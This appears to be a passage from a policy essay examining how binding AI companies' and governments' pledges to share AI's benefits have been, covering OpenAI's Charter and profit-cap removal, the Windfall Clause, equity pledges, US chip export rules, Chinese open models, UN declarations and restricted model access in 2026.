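In 1948, Europe could hardly have punished the United States for stopping its aid. But American officials worried that a poor and divided Europe would elect communist governments or fall under Soviet influence, and that American exporters would lose their customers. Europe's weakness gave the United States a reason to keep paying, because a rival might benefit from it. As with Atoms for Peace, an AI leader without a rival would not have that reason to share.

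## The record so far of pledges to share AI

Companies and governments began promising to share AI when there was still little to share. None of them has a decisive advantage yet, so none has had to choose whether to keep its promise when nobody could punish it for breaking it. But far more money is at stake now than when OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, and some promises have already changed as they became more expensive to keep.

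### OpenAI's Charter and the cap on profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, it said it aimed to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (Fortune, 2026). In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", but no longer mentioned an even distribution. It gave no amounts, dates or recipients, so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise.

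OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, but it would decide for itself whether a project qualified. It has never announced that one did.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing power. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any excess would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep up to $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. These terms were much more precise than the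 Charter, and OpenAI wrote the limits into its investors' contracts.

However, OpenAI warned in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know the cap would not later be raised to 1,000 times. According to 2023 press reports cited in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

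### What replaced the cap

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary shares instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, estimates in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit previously held about 2% of the equity, along with its right to all profits above the caps.

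OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot compare the two arrangements exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the warrant, whose value OpenAI has not fully disclosed, and any later share issues.

| Total returns to all owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
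| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the foundation gains from the change unless total returns exceed about $1.3 trillion. So the change gives the public more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company and less if it becomes overwhelmingly dominant.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If that is right, the public has given up little. But investors would then have had little to gain from removing the caps, and some had pressed for the change. Investors in an October 2024 funding round had reportedly won the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. They may have wanted the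 change because later investors had much lower caps, which their returns might reach even if OpenAI was only ordinarily successful.

OpenAI says that growth serves the mission. Fortune (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, argued that the nonprofit's stake would gain value as the company succeeded. A smaller share of a company that can raise money may be worth more than a larger share of one that can't. Not For Private Gain replied that the public had lost money OpenAI had promised it, unless the new stake and warrant were worth about as much as the old rights.

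The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, secured 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but may weigh it against shareholders' interests in other decisions. OpenAI had originally proposed a nonprofit with no control over the company, so these officials made a difference.

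They did so while OpenAI was still subject to state law and needed their consent to raise capital. This supports the case for settling how pledges will be enforced before a leader pulls ahead. But Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had argued that choosing the directors would not be enough to stop profit-motivated decisions that harmed the public. Almost the same people sit on both boards, and the nonprofit has lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds.

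The attorneys general also made OpenAI adopt the 2018 Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's 2026 principles are looser. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes a shift from commitments by OpenAI to suggestions for the whole industry, including one that governments consider new economic structures.

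### Large assets, small grants

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which listed $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the total. The comparison is a little unfair, because it had received most of its wealth only two months before the year ended and could not spend shares without selling them.

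The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it has not said when it will spend the money. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that Taylor suggested $1 billion for 2026, about 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for this foundation. But Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the minimum does not apply because the foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

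The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants, worth $40.5 million, went to American community groups. Although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, nothing obliges the foundation to send a particular share abroad. A foreign government that had given up its own AI programme in return for a promise to share the benefits could not demand any of the money.

### The Windfall Clause

A more binding proposal came from researchers at Oxford, with some funding from OpenAI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. They measure profits before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would pay:

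- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product
- 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on the part between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above 10%

These rates work like income-tax brackets, so a company always keeps more if it earns more. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1% of gross world product as a windfall. They include the small payments below that level partly to test the system and partly to make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

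Take their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2.32 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| **Total: $5 trillion** | **9.8% on average** | **$488.12 billion** |

Unlike a fixed sum, the payment grows with the company's success, but the company would still keep more than $4.5 trillion.

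O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce the clause. If the bodies that distribute the money take on duties in return, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even if they don't, courts have traditionally favoured enforcing promises to charities, especially when someone has acted on them. Shareholders might object that such a large donation betrays their interests, but courts judge a company's decisions by what its directors could expect at the time, and it is reasonable to make a promise that will probably never cost much. Shareholders would also have only about three years from signing to challenge the clause.

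A company might still try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group. It could pay everything to shareholders first, but a binding debt would limit what it could lawfully distribute. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other loopholes probably remain. The clause would also offer little protection if a government changed the law to keep the company's wealth in the country.

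No major AI company has publicly adopted the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the promise to become more expensive to make once a company sees a windfall coming. That moment may be getting closer. In 2020 they identified only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, as profitable enough to pass the first threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, slightly more than 0.1% of world product. If it had signed, it would have owed a few hundred million dollars.

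In a model by Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021), companies join a windfall clause more often when competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave even after learning one another's capabilities. OpenAI's removal of its profit caps seems to be evidence against this, but the two promises differ. A windfall clause requires a company to give little until it earns a noticeable fraction of the world's income, whereas a cap can limit an early investor's returns in a company that is very successful but earns less than that.

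### Gifts of shares before a stock-market listing

Newer pledges mostly involve company stock. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the 5% worth around $50 billion. The fund would be part of the company. Anthropic said it "might explore" larger donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, but had not settled who would benefit.

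Google set an encouraging precedent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that when the company filed to go public in 2004, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year. Shares also serve as advance payment, because the recipient owns them before the profits arrive. But control over the shares matters as much as their number, since a fund inside the company cannot easily oppose its management.

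Other proposals are explicitly national. Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the aim is a fund that would share AI returns with citizens. Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

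Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, they are offering a share to the people whose government can do most to help or harm them. Few foreign governments have similar leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij name India as a possible exception, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could bargain over access to Indian customers.

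### American chips: permission to buy

Much of what governments describe as sharing AI is selling it. Some offers are gifts, and almost no offer creates a duty that another country could enforce.

| Offer | Kind | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip allowances, January 2025 | Permission to buy | Yes, and it did within four months |
| American AI Exports Program, from July 2025 | Sales with government support | Yes, through export controls |
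| Chinese training and workshops | Gift | Only future courses |
| Chinese open-weight models | Gift from companies | Not the copies people already have |
| United Nations and summit declarations | Political pledge | They promised little that was specific |

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by how many advanced American AI chips they could buy. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 by the end of 2027, or twice as many if their governments signed a security agreement with the United States.

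Critics saw these ceilings as an insult to friendly countries, but they also gave governments some idea of what they could buy and what they had to do to get more. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. Governments that had begun planning around the ceilings had no claim to compensation.

Washington then negotiated with countries individually. That month it announced plans with the United Arab Emirates for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres. In November the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or their equivalent. Both countries had money and energy to offer in return, which most developing countries lack.

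President Trump also created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models, software and security, and the government helps with loans and diplomacy. One of the program's stated aims is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Those countries would probably become more dependent on American AI instead, but a package could still be very useful to a country with no other way to build a data centre.

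China has seen how quickly the terms of access can change. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and in July it said it would allow them again. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. They may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, but expecting another cut-off would itself be a good reason to do that.

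### Chinese training and open models

China has presented itself as the champion of countries that lack AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building (help with skills, data and infrastructure), which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China followed it with an action plan that offered training and joint research, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The action plan did not commit China to a fixed sum or give other countries a right to its best models.

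The more valuable gift may have come from companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have released the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. They suggest that formal benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI widely enough.

But these companies have been competing with stronger American rivals, and free models are a good way to win users. They have made no binding promise to release future models, and their reason to share, like that behind Atoms for Peace, would weaken if they took a long lead.

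### United Nations and summit pledges

UN members have repeatedly agreed that everyone should benefit from AI. In March 2024, a few months before the Chinese-led resolution, they adopted an American-led one that called for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. In the Global Digital Compact that September, they asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to fund AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions. None of these texts requires any country to pay a specific amount.

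The AI summits have produced some money. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits, but its commitments were voluntary. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked there for a $3 billion global fund for developing countries' skills, data and computing power, which is about 44 cents for each of the roughly 6.8 billion people in those countries.

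By the General Assembly in September 2026, discussion of AI had shifted from its benefits mainly to its dangers. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomes world leaders' calls for capacity-building but asks for practical measures. According to the institute's account of the week, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

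Governments promised so little in these pledges that it would be hard to accuse any of them of breaking one. The pledges may still help countries agree on a definite share later. For now, the strongest duties to share AI's gains are those that two American states can enforce against OpenAI.

### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Until 2026, most people who could pay for a leading American model could use it, at least in countries where its developer operated. In April of that year, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

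Its named launch partners were American companies and organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model that month. The testing let British officials judge the danger, but it did not let British hospitals and banks use the model to look for flaws.

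Countries outside the programme could benefit without access. The Linux Foundation supports software that runs on servers around the world, so a repair made in the United States could protect a hospital in Kenya. Once the hospital has installed the repair, nobody can take it back. But the participants could choose which systems to examine first, and a foreign government with its own unusual software would have to wait or find another tool.

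OpenAI also limited access that month, offering a version of its GPT-5.4 model for cybersecurity work to vetted defenders. Both companies had a serious reason for caution, since criminals could use the same abilities to break into computers. But a leader that wanted to keep its best model for itself could give the same reason, and outsiders, including those promised a share of the benefits, might be unable to tell whether that was its real motive.

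On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so a government with access to Fable 5 might not get its full abilities for the tasks it cared about most. Three days later, the American order described earlier barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain was not exempt, even though its institute had been trusted with the earlier model in April.

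Access returned after 18 days, which suggests that a cut-off need not be permanent. But the circumstances favoured its return. Anthropic was losing sales and disagreed with the government about the danger, and foreign customers could turn to other suppliers. A dominant leader would be under less pressure to restore access.
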